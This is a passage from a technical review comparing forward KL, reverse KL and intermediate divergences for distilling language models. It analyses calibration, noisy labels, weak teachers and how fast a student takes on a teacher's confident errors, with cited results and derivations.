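The lost spread also has a different cause. The surveyor's q is narrow because it cannot represent a correlation, and more fitting would not change that. A language model has no such limit on any single next token, so if reverse KL leaves it too certain there, the cause must be shared weights or unfinished training. The Gaussian calculation therefore shows how reverse KL can lose uncertainty, but only experiments can show how much a real student loses.

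The statisticians' practical reason for using reverse KL also doesn't apply to distilling language models. The teacher can supply its probabilities for every possible next token, so the average that forward KL requires at each step is a simple sum. The average is hard to compute only for forward KL over whole responses.

### Forward and reverse KL on ordinary text

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) compares the two directions directly. The researchers trained several hundred students to work out how a student's performance depends on its size, its training data and its teacher. The students learned to predict web text from the teacher's probabilities alone, without being told which token actually came next. Nearly all of these runs used forward KL. To check that choice, the researchers trained a student of 546 million parameters with forward KL and another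 with reverse KL, using a teacher of 1.82 billion.

The researchers measured each student's cross-entropy on the text, which is the log loss for predicting the next token. The student trained with forward KL scored 2.42 and the one trained with reverse KL scored 2.70, where lower is better. The 0.28 difference means the forward-KL student gave the correct token about 32% more probability, on a geometric average. They recommend forward KL on this evidence and add that it takes slightly less compute.

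Someone who prefers reverse KL can reply that the test favours forward KL, which amounts to cross-entropy training on the teacher's probabilities. If those probabilities are close to the real frequencies of words in the text, the forward-KL student has trained on nearly the same quantity that the test measures. The reverse-KL student has trained on a different quantity, and log loss heavily penalizes the mistakes it is most likely to make. If it matched the other student on 96% of tokens but gave the correct token a thousandth as much probability on the remaining 4%, that would account for the whole difference. Such a student might still write good text, because a model can be fluent without ever using certain rare but valid words.

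The reply holds for writing quality. Cross-entropy measures how well a student predicts text that people wrote, while Gu and colleagues were concerned with the text the student generates. A student can do well on one and badly on the other, so these numbers do not contradict the gains they reported with reverse KL.

This objection is less convincing against the claim about uncertainty. A model gets the best possible expected log loss only by stating the true probabilities, so the test rewards what forward KL's supporters want to keep. The test also uses real text instead of the teacher's predictions. If the teacher had been badly wrong about word frequencies, a student that copied it closely would have scored badly too. The comparison gives good reason to prefer forward KL when the goal is accurate probabilities and the teacher is good.

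It provides much less evidence about weak teachers, because the teacher had more than three times as many parameters as the student. It also covers only one pair of models, trained on text from a fixed dataset, whereas Agarwal and colleagues saw the clearest advantages for reverse KL when students trained on text they had generated themselves.

### What the teacher's small probabilities are worth

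Other experiments in the same study help show whether a teacher's less likely answers carry information or noise, without changing the direction of the divergence. In one, Busbridge and colleagues kept only the teacher's 128 most likely tokens at each step, out of a vocabulary of about 32,000, and set the other probabilities to zero. The students' cross-entropy rose by 0.11. In another, they kept the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities added up to 90%, and cross-entropy rose by 0.13. The discarded probabilities were therefore useful, at least for predicting text.

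The same caution applies here, since a student that learns to give rare tokens no probability will have a high log loss when one turns up. When the researchers kept 128 tokens but gave the actual next token a 30% weight in the objective, the students came within 0.01 of those trained on the teacher's full distribution. Much of the information in the tail was apparently about which rare words occur in real text, and students can get that from the text itself, though people who rely on a weak teacher usually don't have that option.

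They also varied the temperature, which Hinton and colleagues had raised for their image classifiers, and got the best results at every size by leaving it at 1. They suggest this is because text is inherently ambiguous, with many valid continuations, and the student benefits from learning exactly how ambiguous it is. Sharpening the teacher's distribution with a lower temperature made the students worse, which is evidence against the idea that the teacher's less likely choices are mostly noise. However, these findings are averages over all tokens, so they could hide a teacher that is reliable on ordinary prose but unreliable on hard factual questions.

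A harsher test removed the teacher's uncertainty altogether. Students with 198 million parameters, trained only on the teacher's single most likely token, became mostly overconfident. Their calibration on real text worsened with further training, while students trained on the full distribution became better calibrated. This target is more extreme than reverse KL, which still rewards the student for keeping some entropy. But the result shows that overconfidence caused by a poor target may grow with training, so developers cannot count on more data to fix it.

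### Weak teachers and forward KL

The study includes evidence that a student can copy a weak teacher's uncertainty without also copying its errors. Some teachers were smaller than their students, and some of these students reached a lower cross-entropy on real text than their teachers after training with forward KL on the teacher's probabilities alone. Forward KL therefore does not prevent a student from improving on a weak teacher. Researchers who see such an improvement with reverse KL need a forward-KL comparison before attributing it to the direction of the divergence.

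Lower average cross-entropy doesn't show that the students rejected answers about which their teachers were confidently wrong, because it could come from many small improvements in predicting ordinary words. The researchers also didn't report results for reverse KL with the same weak teachers, and it might have done better or worse.

They tested training objectives that combine the actual next token with the teacher's probabilities. The balance usually made little difference as long as the teacher had more than half the weight. Students did better with less weight on the teacher only when the teacher was particularly weak, because they could then learn more from the real text.

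## The case for divergences between the two directions

A single answer can make either direction of KL arbitrarily large. Researchers who favour divergences between the two want to limit that penalty so that a few extreme probabilities cannot dominate training. They also want the divergence to be adjustable, because a student should match some teachers more closely than others.

### How large each divergence can get

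If the teacher and student have no answer in common, every term p^α q^(1−α) is zero for α between 0 and 1. The alpha-divergence then takes its largest value, 1/(α(1−α)). This maximum is lowest at α = ½ and rises towards infinity as α approaches 0 or 1.

| Divergence | Place in the alpha family | Largest possible value |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | α = 0 | Infinite |
| Hellinger | α = ½ | 4 |
| Forward KL | α = 1 | Infinite |
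| Chi-squared | α = 2 | Infinite |
| Jensen-Shannon, equal mixture | Outside | 0.69 |
| Skew KL, 10% mixing | Outside | 2.30 |
| Skew reverse KL, 10% mixing | Outside | 2.30 |

Chi-squared lies beyond forward KL, not between the two directions, and pushes the student even harder to cover the teacher's distribution. The divergences in the last three rows have ceilings because they compare a distribution with a mixture. *DistiLLM* (Ko, Kim and colleagues, 2024) introduced the skewed versions to language model distillation. Skew KL is KL(p‖λp + (1−λ)q), and skew reverse KL is KL(q‖(1−λ)p + λq). With λ = 0.1, the distribution on the left has a weight of one tenth in the mixture, so the ratio inside the logarithm never exceeds 10 and the divergence never exceeds log 10, or 2.30.

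A divergence with a low maximum can still be strict once the student is close to the teacher. *Rethinking Knowledge Distillation for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) proves that, for every α strictly between 0 and 1, the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions) is at most the square root of half the divergence. So if the Hellinger value is 0.02, the student's and teacher's probabilities for any answer differ by at most 0.1.

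### A label the student finds implausible

Weak supervisors often name one answer without giving probabilities. Ordinary fine-tuning on text has the same form. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) writes it as cross-entropy against a target that puts probability 1 on the observed token. With such a target, only the labelled answer y contributes to the sum in the alpha-divergence, which becomes

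D_α = (1 − q_y^(1−α)) / (α(1−α)).

*Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (Zhang and Sabuncu, 2018) had reached the same loss from another starting point. Large networks trained with cross-entropy can memorize wrong labels. Mean absolute error is less sensitive to wrong labels but can train poorly on difficult data. The paper proposed a family of losses between the two, (1 − q_y^k)/k. Setting k = 1 − α gives the alpha-divergence, apart from a constant factor of α.

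The family approaches cross-entropy, −log q_y, as α goes to 1. As α goes to 0, it approaches reverse KL, which is infinite because the student always gives the unlabelled answers some probability. Multiplying the divergence by α before taking this limit gives a finite value, 1 − q_y, which is half the mean absolute error, with the error summed, not averaged, over the answers.

Cross-entropy raises the label's logit with a gradient of size 1 − q_y. The alpha-divergence multiplies that gradient by q_y^(1−α) and by a constant 1/α, which a change in the learning rate can offset. If the student gives the label a probability of 0.001 and α = ½, the first factor is the square root of 0.001, or about 0.03. The same calculation for the other losses gives the following factors, scaled so that each is 1 when the student gives the label nearly all its probability.

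| Loss for a single label | q_y = 0.5 | q_y = 0.1 | q_y = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared (α = 2) | 2 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Cross-entropy (α = 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hellinger (α = ½) | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.032 |
| Skew KL, 10% mixing | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.010 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.010 |
| 1 − q_y (limit at α = 0) | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.001 |

Skew KL takes the teacher as its first argument, as forward KL does, but a very implausible label influences the student less under skew KL than under Hellinger. For hard labels, direction therefore matters less than how the loss behaves when q_y, the student's probability for the label, is close to zero.

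Suppose a student assigns probability 0.001 to Sydney being the capital of Australia and nearly all the rest to Canberra, but a weak teacher gives the label "Sydney". Under Hellinger, that label has about 3% of its usual effect. The student may also assign 0.001 to the correct answer about something that happened after its training data ended, and that label would be weakened just as much. Because the loss depends only on q_y, it reduces the harm from wrong labels that the student rates as unlikely, but also slows learning from correct ones.

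### Hard labels also sharpen the student

A second effect arises when a student has to give the same probabilities q to many inputs whose labels differ. Let p_i now be the fraction of those inputs with label i. The student minimises the average loss, Σ p_i (1 − q_i^(1−α))/(1−α). At the minimum, p_i q_i^(−α) is the same for every label, so q_i is proportional to p_i^(1/α).

At α = ½, the student therefore learns the squares of the label frequencies, rescaled to sum to one. If labels A, B and C occur 60%, 39% and 1% of the time, the student assigns them probabilities of 0.70, 0.30 and 0.0002. Every divergence would have the same optimum with soft targets, at 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, but replacing those targets with sampled labels makes the optimum depend on the divergence.

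The student's top answer is still the most common label. If the teacher mislabels most of a group of inputs that the student cannot tell apart, α = ½ makes the student more certain of the mistake.

Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, show how far sharpening can go in text. They prove that GOLD, an existing training method that weights each token by the square root of the student's probability for it, corresponds to α = ½. They then trained a model of about a billion parameters to write stories and compared its output with reference stories, measuring precision (how much of the output is plausible) and recall (how much of the reference variety it covers).

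| Training loss | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GOLD (α = ½) | 99.3 | 0.2 |
| Cross-entropy (α = 1) | 81.4 | 8.9 |
| α = 1.4 | 54.2 | 11.9 |

GOLD made almost all the stories plausible but removed nearly all their variety. Such training would probably remove a weak teacher's rare errors, along with most of the valid alternatives.

### Fine-tuning on text the student finds unlikely

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tested whether ignoring implausible labels helps language models in *Beyond Log Likelihood*. They used the same family of losses, with an exponent equal to 1 − α, and mostly compared cross-entropy with the limit at α = 0, the plain probability loss. Before fine-tuning, the models knew some of the chosen subjects well, some partly and some hardly at all. The least familiar subject was puzzles about words drawn in large letters made of keyboard characters.

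| Subject | Average probability of the training tokens beforehand | Model | Score with cross-entropy | Score with plain probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.81 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.7 | 36.5 |
| Medicine | About 0.5 | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Letter puzzles | About 0.01 | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.2 | 0.0 |

The pattern held for the other models. Plain probability did better on maths for all four models tested, the medical results were close, and no model trained with plain probability solved any puzzles. In a finer sweep of the family, maths scores peaked near α = 0. Puzzle scores were highest at α = 0.9, the setting closest to cross-entropy, and fell quickly as α moved away from it.

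Another test suggests that most of the gain in maths comes from ignoring implausible tokens. When Li, Qiu and colleagues kept cross-entropy but skipped every token the model gave a probability below 0.2, the maths model in the table scored 38.2, slightly above its score with plain probability.

The maths case seems similar to that of a strong student with a weak teacher, in that the student already knows a good deal, but its training texts were worked solutions rather than a weak model's guesses. The student can give a token in a correct solution a low probability merely because it would have phrased the step differently, so the gains don't measure how many errors it rejected. Li, Qiu and colleagues also warn that a model's probabilities can be a poor guide to its ability when it is confidently wrong.

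The plain probability loss is now also used in reasoning distillation, where *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) calls it "recently popularized" and uses both losses in its experiments.

Fixing α in advance means deciding before training how far to trust the student. Birrell and Ebrahimi (2025), in *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels*, instead adjust the weighting during training. They reweight the training examples to reduce the average loss, while an f-divergence limits how far the weights can move from equality. If the divergence is KL and the loss is cross-entropy, each example's weight is proportional to a power of q_y, as in the alpha family. The power changes during training to keep the total reweighting within a set limit.

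The proof that the correct classifier is the unique solution assumes that the share of wrong labels is the same for every input, that the budget matches that share, and that the correct label is still the most common one for each input. Random clerical errors might satisfy the last condition, but the errors of a weak teacher that always makes the same mistake on the same question do not.

### What statisticians learned about intermediate values

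Variational inference gives clearer evidence about coverage, because its target distribution is what statisticians want to match. Li and Gal report that earlier studies of Bayesian neural networks often got better approximations with other values of α than with reverse KL, and that the Hellinger distance had performed best in practice. Those studies applied the divergence to one data point's contribution at a time instead of to the whole posterior, so even with α = 1 the approximation can fit a single peak with a realistic width, without stretching across all the peaks.

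*Alpha-Beta Divergence For Variational Inference* (Regli and Silva, 2018) describes a related method by Li and Turner that uses the Rényi divergence, log(Σ p^α q^(1−α)) / (α − 1). For a single target distribution and α between 0 and 1, the Rényi and alpha-divergences have the same best fit. With a hard label, however, the Rényi divergence is (1−α) log q_y / (α−1) = −log q_y for every α, which is ordinary cross-entropy. The logarithm therefore removes all the protection against implausible labels.

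Regli and Silva argue that the single parameter α is not enough. A good approximation should be wide where the data leave real uncertainty but ignore a few corrupted data points, and α cannot control both separately. They use a version of the alpha-beta divergence, which has two parameters. One mainly controls coverage, and the sum of the two controls how much weight outliers get.

Raising α to get more coverage also makes training unstable. Wang, Liu and Liu (2018), in *Variational Inference with Tail-adaptive f-Divergence*, trace the problem to sampling. Statisticians usually estimate the divergence by drawing samples from q and averaging (p/q)^α. If q is narrower than p, the ratio is enormous where samples rarely fall, so one sample there can dominate the estimate. When p and the narrower q are Gaussians with the same mean, the expected value of (p/q)^α under q is finite only if α is below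 σ_p²/(σ_p² − σ_q²), where σ_p² and σ_q² are their variances.

In the surveyor's example, the reverse-KL fit gave each height a variance of 0.19 when the true variance was 1. For a single height, this puts the limit on α at 1.23. The chi-squared divergence is therefore infinite for this fit. Forward KL is finite, but its estimate has infinite variance because the variance depends on the square of the ratio p/q. At α = ½, the square of the averaged quantity is p/q, whose average is 1, so the variance stays finite however narrow q is. Wang, Liu and Liu keep the gradients under control by weighting each sample by the rank of its ratio instead of the ratio.

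Distillation usually avoids this sampling problem because the teacher can supply every next-token probability. But values of α above 1 still magnify the gradient for labels to which the student gives low probability, by a factor of 1,000 in the chi-squared example. Verine and colleagues found that the losses they designed for coverage could be less stable than cross-entropy.

### When a ceiling is dangerous

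In generalised variational inference, statisticians choose a loss that measures how well the parameters fit the data and, separately, a divergence that keeps q close to the prior. The loss alone favours a q that puts all its probability on the best parameter value. With continuous parameters, the KL divergence from such a q to the prior is infinite, so including it rules out that solution.

The Hellinger penalty for the same collapse is at most 4. With 1,000 data points, a q concentrated on the best value beats any wider q whose average loss per data point is more than 0.004 higher. Because the penalty is bounded, it matters less as the data accumulate, and the approximation can lose all its uncertainty.

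In distillation with soft targets, by contrast, the divergence measures how closely the student fits its teacher, and no competing term pushes the student towards a single answer. The ceiling on the divergence limits how much one example can contribute to the loss. The danger could return if an engineer added another objective, such as a reward for high-scoring text, and relied on a bounded divergence to keep the student near its teacher.

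### Results in language model distillation

*f-Divergence Minimization for Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared four divergences on students with fewer layers than their teachers. The scores measure overlap with reference texts, and higher is better.

| Task | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Jensen-Shannon | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing structured data | 46.24 | 45.63 | 46.85 | 46.95 |
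| Summarising news | 33.71 | 33.92 | 34.03 | 34.10 |
| English-Romanian translation | 21.45 | 20.46 | 21.91 | 21.73 |
| Dialogue | 9.81 | 10.48 | 11.55 | 11.39 |

Both symmetric divergences outperformed both directions of KL in every row of the results table. Forward KL did better than reverse KL on translation, where few outputs are acceptable, and worse on dialogue, where many are. But most of the margins are small, and Wen and colleagues ran each model only once. They also discovered after publication that they had calculated the Jensen-Shannon mixture incorrectly for whole texts, so their version is an approximation.

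A larger problem for the comparison is that the students trained on text from different sources. The forward-KL students trained on text the teacher generated, the reverse-KL students on text they generated themselves, and the symmetric versions on both. Some of the symmetric versions' advantage may come from that mixture.

The symmetric divergences also did not always fall between forward and reverse KL on coverage. On translation, Wen and colleagues measured how improbable the teacher's outputs were under each student. The figure was 0.82 for forward KL, 1.60 for reverse KL and 1.78 for total variation, so total variation gave the worst coverage of the three.

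Two later studies hold the text fixed. In both, a teacher with 1.5 billion parameters trained a student with about 0.1 billion to follow instructions. Ko and colleagues tested the skewed divergences, and Wang, Yang and colleagues, who developed ABKD, tested the alpha-beta family. Averaging each study's overlap scores across the same five test sets gives:

| Divergence | Ko and colleagues | Wang, Yang and colleagues |
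|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 18.9 | 17.1 |
| Reverse KL | 19.3 | 20.2 |
| Weighted sum of the two | – | 17.9 |
| Generalised Jensen-Shannon | 20.8 | – |
| Hellinger | – | 20.8 |
| Alpha-divergence | – | 21.3 |
| Skew KL | 21.6 | – |
| Skew reverse KL | 21.7 | – |
| Alpha-beta divergence | – | 22.2 |

Skewing raised the average by about 2.5 points for both directions, and afterwards they differed by less than 0.1. This suggests, as Ko and colleagues also argue, that much of the harm attributed to direction comes from extreme ratios between the teacher's and student's probabilities. When the student gives almost no probability to an output that the teacher gives high probability, the forward-KL gradient with respect to the student's probability becomes huge and noisy. Mixing 10% of the teacher's distribution into the student's limits this effect. Ko and colleagues got their best results with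 that amount and found that larger amounts hurt skew reverse KL more than skew KL.

Adding forward and reverse KL did much worse than using an intermediate divergence. The sum is infinite whenever either term is, so it has the problems of both.

ABKD divides the gradient into two parts. The parameter α controls how the loss measures the gap between the teacher's and student's probabilities, and β controls how much extra weight goes to answers the student already favours, through a factor of q^β. In the ordinary alpha family, α and β must sum to 1, so lowering α raises β. When the student assigns a low probability to a hard label, β alone sets the down-weighting. Raising β makes the student learn less from such labels, which protects it when they are wrong.

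Wang, Yang and colleagues criticise Jensen-Shannon divergence because its gradient vanishes when teacher and student are far apart, as they often are early in training. Researchers who work with noisy labels want a similar effect, because it stops a confident student from learning a wrong label. Whether a vanishing gradient is a fault therefore depends on which model is more likely to be right when the two disagree, and this is nearly always the teacher when the teacher is large and the student is untrained.

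These results are therefore good evidence that intermediate divergences work well in ordinary distillation, but weak evidence about whether they help a student reject its teacher's errors. Differences between the studies are another reason for caution. Their forward-KL averages are 1.8 points apart, although they used models of the same size and the same tests. Reverse KL scores 3.1 points higher than forward KL in one study and 0.3 higher in the other. Ko and colleagues added a language-modelling loss on general text, while ABKD added a cross-entropy loss on the reference answers. The alpha-beta divergence also has two settings to tune, which gives it more chances to score well.

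Later methods have mostly built on the skewed divergences. *DistiLLM-2* (2025) adds a contrastive objective, and *Validity-Calibrated Reasoning Distillation* (2026) chooses skewing because it is more stable when teacher and student continue from different text. *Distilling What Matters* (2026) instead changes the divergence from token to token, depending on whether the teacher or the student is more confident, and proves that no fixed amount of skew or fixed β can do the same. With a weak teacher, this could let the student keep an answer it knows while still learning from the teacher elsewhere. But because the method relies on the two models' confidence, it has the same weakness as Kim and Baek's method when a weak teacher makes confident mistakes.

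## The case that direction changes the speed of learning and not its end point

Wu and colleagues reject the bell-curve picture because a language model can give the next token almost any set of probabilities, so training with either direction of KL should eventually bring the student's probabilities to the teacher's. On this view, direction affects only how the student gets there and how fast, and students differ because engineers stop training early.

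Wu and colleagues were writing about small students, but their view also implies that a student more capable than its teacher can reproduce even the teacher's confident mistakes. With enough training on the teacher's probabilities alone, it will do so under either forward or reverse KL. Reverse KL could then help only by making the student learn those mistakes more slowly than everything else.

### Near the teacher, the directions agree

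Write the student's probability for each answer as q = p(1 + δ), where δ is its relative error. Both distributions sum to 1, so Σ pδ = 0. Expanding the logarithms gives

Forward KL = −Σ p log(1 + δ) = ½ Σ pδ² − ⅓ Σ pδ³ + …

Reverse KL = Σ p(1 + δ) log(1 + δ) = ½ Σ pδ² − ⅙ Σ pδ³ + …

Expanded around q = p, where p is the teacher's distribution and q is the student's, the forward and reverse KL divergences have the same leading term, ½ Σ (q − p)²/p. Every other member of the alpha family also has this leading term, so all these divergences have nearly the same gradient when the student's relative errors are small.

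Suppose the teacher gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01. If a student gives them 0.58, 0.41 and 0.01, forward and reverse KL are both about 0.00084. A second student gives A and B probabilities close to the teacher's, 0.605 and 0.3949, but gives C only 0.0001. Its forward KL is 0.036 and its reverse KL is 0.009, and forward KL pushes C's logit upwards about 21 times as hard as reverse KL does. The expansion fails for this student because its probability for C is 99% too low, and a language model's vocabulary contains tens of thousands of rare tokens like C.

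Zucchet and Linderman show that the gradients agree for any fixed source of training text. In their toy model, when the student had few enough contexts to learn, it finished with almost the same entropy as its teacher under either divergence. They conclude that the choice of divergence matters only if the student cannot represent the teacher or starts far from it. A student that is sure of the right answer is about as far as possible from a teacher that is sure of a wrong one, so local agreement between the gradients doesn't show whether the student will copy the teacher's confident mistakes.

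### Head first or tail first

Wu and colleagues trained two students from the same starting point for 250 epochs in one of their toy runs, one with forward KL and one with reverse KL. At epochs 5, 15 and 25, the forward-KL student fitted the head of the teacher's distribution (its most likely answers) better, and the reverse-KL student fitted the tail better. By epoch 250, both matched the teacher's distribution.

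Forward KL depends mostly on the teacher's likely answers, while reverse KL mainly penalises the student for giving an answer more probability than the teacher does, which happens most easily in the tail. Fitting the tail early therefore means removing probability from answers to which the teacher gives low probability. Li and colleagues point out that this is different from adding probability where the student has very little.

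Wu and colleagues then trained language models on about 14,000 instructions with responses. A GPT-2 teacher with 1.5 billion parameters taught a student with 120 million for 20 epochs, and a LLaMA teacher with 6.7 billion taught a student with 1.1 billion for 10 epochs. These are the students' Rouge-L scores, averaged over three test sets:

| Training | GPT-2 student | TinyLLaMA student |
|---|---|---|
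| Fine-tuning without a teacher | 19.31 | 25.27 |
| Forward KL | 19.79 | 25.75 |
| Reverse KL | 19.95 | 26.91 |
| Equal mix of the two | 20.52 | 28.51 |
| Adaptive mix | 21.67 | 28.94 |
| The teacher itself | 28.61 | 31.36 |

Reverse KL scored higher in five of the six comparisons on individual test sets, but by at most 1.71 points, and Wu and colleagues call the gap minor. The gap was wider on some kinds of instruction. On questions about a supplied text, the TinyLLaMA student scored 27.46 with forward KL and 23.99 with reverse KL, while on brainstorming it scored 15.59 with forward KL and 19.40 with reverse KL.

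These results don't show that the two directions lead language models to the same end point. Every student finished below its teacher, and Wu and colleagues did not continue any run until the two directions converged. Their evidence for a shared end point comes from the gradients and from toy distributions in which each probability could change freely.

Wu and colleagues tried to use the head-and-tail pattern in their adaptive mix. At each token, the head is the teacher's most likely answers, just enough of them to reach half the total probability. The method sums the absolute gaps between teacher and student in the head and in the tail, then weights forward KL by the head's share of the total gap. For the teacher above and a student that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, the gap is 0.20 in the head and 0.38 in the tail, so forward KL gets 34% of the weight and reverse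 KL 66%. When Wu and colleagues swapped the weights, the GPT-2 student did worse on all three test sets.

The adaptive mix did not do well in a later comparison. In *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation*, Luong, Tran and Chen trained GPT-2 students on fixed text written by the teacher. For the smallest student, the adaptive mix averaged 15.71, below forward KL at 16.66 and reverse KL at 19.34. The head-and-tail pattern may be real, but it is not yet a reliable way to decide how to mix the two directions.

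### Very large vocabularies

Luong, Tran and Chen accept that the two directions share an optimum but doubt that this matters much in practice, because a student reaches that optimum only if it has enough capacity and the optimiser finds the exact solution. They argue that reverse KL's advantage comes from short training and also from the structure of language models, which have huge vocabularies and often learn from much larger teachers.

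The experiments fitted toy distributions of two sizes. With 1,000 possible answers, forward and reverse KL gave different results at epochs 50 and 100 but nearly the same result by epoch 300. With 50,000, about the size of GPT-2's vocabulary, the reverse-KL student was still much closer to the teacher than the forward-KL student at epoch 300.

They attribute the difference to a factor of q_j, the student's probability of giving answer j, in the reverse KL gradient for that answer. The gradient is close to zero for answers the student hardly ever gives, so reverse KL adjusts far fewer answers at once than forward KL does.

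The 50,000-answer toy example still shows only a difference in speed. Forward KL can take longer than 300 epochs, but the example doesn't show that it would reach a different end point. *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (2026) derives the same vanishing gradient and describes it as a local result about training speed within a limited budget. The paper adds that the student may still learn a neglected token through other contexts.

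In Luong, Tran and Chen's language model experiments, reverse KL's lead shrank as the students grew:

| Student and teacher | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 0.12 billion from 1.5 billion | 16.66 | 19.34 | 2.68 |
| GPT-2, 0.34 billion from 1.5 billion | 19.55 | 20.51 | 0.96 |
| OPT, 1.3 billion from 6.7 billion | 20.91 | 21.07 | 0.16 |

Their capacity argument predicts this pattern, but so does the view that only speed differs, because a larger student may also get closer to its teacher in the same number of epochs.

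If direction mainly affects the speed of learning, its apparent advantage should depend on other training settings. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) varied the direction, the source of the text and the learning rate (the size of each update) separately. They distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama models into 1-billion-parameter students over 150 steps, on medical, scientific and arithmetic questions. Average accuracy stayed between 71% and 73% with forward KL, but ranged from 35% to 72% with reverse KL. Although the best results were almost the same in both directions, a comparison at one badly chosen learning rate would have shown a large gap.

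Luong and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Temperature in Large Language Model Distillation*, report that reverse KL does better on instruction following at a temperature of 1, but forward KL does better at higher temperatures. They explain that raising the temperature gives forward KL much more information about the less likely tokens, while it mostly rescales reverse KL's gradients. An exact match with the teacher is still optimal when both models' logits are divided by the same temperature, so the ranking must change because the students have not reached that match.

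### How fast a student gives up a right answer

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and let p and q be the teacher's and student's probabilities for the wrong one. Training changes the student's log-odds, z = logit q = log(q/(1−q)). A small increase in z raises q by q(1−q) times that increase.

Forward KL is −p log q − (1−p) log(1−q), plus a constant. Its slope with respect to q is (q − p)/(q(1−q)). Multiplying by q(1−q) gives a slope of q − p with respect to z. Gradient descent moves the student against the slope, so

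Forward push = p − q.

Reverse KL is q log(q/p) + (1−q) log((1−q)/(1−p)). Its slope with respect to q is logit q − logit p, so the same multiplication gives

Reverse push = q(1−q)(logit p − logit q).

If the model has a separate logit for each answer, the two logits move in opposite directions. That doubles both pushes but leaves their ratio unchanged.

In the next example, the teacher assigns 99.9% probability to the wrong answer. The table gives the initial push towards the error and the time the student takes to reach even odds. Time is the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate, assuming small steps.

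| Student's confidence in the right answer | Forward push | Reverse push | Forward time | Reverse time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 0.999 | 0.002 | 10.2 | 667 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 0.014 | 7.9 | 80 |
| 99% | 0.989 | 0.114 | 5.6 | 10.5 |
| 90% | 0.899 | 0.819 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 0.499 | 1.73 | – | – |

When a student is 99.9% sure of the right answer, reverse KL initially pushes it towards the wrong answer about 70 times more weakly than forward KL does. The push strengthens as the student gives the wrong answer more probability, so the student takes only about ten times as long to reach even odds as it would under forward KL. When the student is evenly split, reverse KL pushes it towards the wrong answer more than three times as hard as forward KL does.

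By this calculation, a student must start about 97% sure of the right answer before reverse KL takes longer than forward KL to bring it down to even odds. Reverse KL therefore protects only answers the student is already almost certain of. When a capable student leans towards the right answer but still has doubts, a confidently wrong teacher can do more damage through reverse KL than through forward KL.

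Reverse KL also protects the student's own errors. If the student is 99.9% sure of a wrong answer and the teacher is 99.9% sure of the right one, the numbers are the same, so reverse KL delays the correction.

The formula also accounts for Wu and colleagues' observation about the tail. If the student assigns an answer a probability of 0.1 and the teacher assigns it 0.001, reverse KL pushes the student's log-odds down with a strength of 0.42. If the two probabilities are swapped, it pushes them up with a strength of 0.005. Forward KL pushes with a strength of 0.099 in both cases.

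### When the student cannot match every answer

With more than two answers, reverse KL adds another push. Luong, Tran and Chen split the divergence into a part for one chosen answer against all the rest and a part for how the remaining probability is divided. Writing p and q for the two models' probabilities for the chosen answer, the push on its logit is

q(1−q)(logit p − logit q + M).

M is the reverse KL between the student's and teacher's distributions over the other answers, after rescaling each to sum to 1. It is never negative, so a mismatch among the other answers always pushes the chosen answer's probability up, even if that probability is already correct. The student can lower its loss by moving probability away from the other answers, without learning to divide it among them correctly.

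Suppose a student cannot distinguish B from C and has to give them equal probabilities, while the teacher still gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01. M is then 1.16, and reverse KL stops pushing on A only when the student gives it a probability of 0.83. Forward KL would leave A at 0.60 and give B and C 0.20 each, so in this case the two directions have different end points however long training lasts. If B is the right answer, the reverse-KL student ends up more certain of the teacher's error than the teacher is.

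Luong, Tran and Chen found that students' average confidence in their predictions was 0.91 with reverse KL and 0.75 with forward KL. When they changed the objective to remove the extra push, average scores rose from 19.34 to 20.83 for the smallest GPT-2 student and from 21.07 to 23.11 for the OPT student. The change also made students train harder on the other answers, which may explain some of the improvement.

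### Limits of the speed formula

The formula averages over all the tokens a student might sample, but many implementations score only the token it did sample. *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that the size of the resulting update depends on the product of two terms: the gap between the two models' log-probabilities for the token, and one minus the student's probability for it. Rare tokens therefore produce large updates when they are sampled.

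The student that is 99.9% sure of the right answer samples the wrong one only once in 1,000 samples on average. That sample produces a push of 6.9 towards the error, and each of the other 999 produces a push of about 0.007 in the same direction. The average push is 0.014, which matches the formula, but half of it comes from the one rare sample. Two runs with the same settings could therefore learn the same error at quite different times.

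A language model also doesn't have separate log-odds for every decision. Its contexts share parameters, so training on one question can change the answer to another, and when a decision's own gradient is tiny, these side effects may outweigh that gradient's effect. A further complication is that Adam, a standard optimiser, divides each parameter's update by a running measure of the size of its recent gradients. If reverse KL made every gradient 70 times smaller, Adam would cancel nearly all the difference.

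Li and colleagues compared the formula with the changes in log-odds at 1,424 decisions. The students' starting probabilities for the error ranged from about two in 100 million to about one in 100. The formula implies that the changes should be almost proportional to those probabilities, but under reverse KL the size of the changes was almost unrelated to them. This may not be a fair test, because the students did not necessarily encounter those exact contexts in training. Even so, Li and colleagues rely on the formula only for the direction of change and the end point, not for the speed. In their tests with planted errors, some students that had resisted an error under reverse KL acquired it when trained for longer.

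## What each divergence does with a confident mistake

If a student can match its teacher on every input, both directions of KL have the same optimum, which is an exact copy of the teacher, including its mistakes. When the student can't distinguish some inputs, it has to give them the same output distribution, and the best compromise between the teacher's answers depends on the direction of KL.

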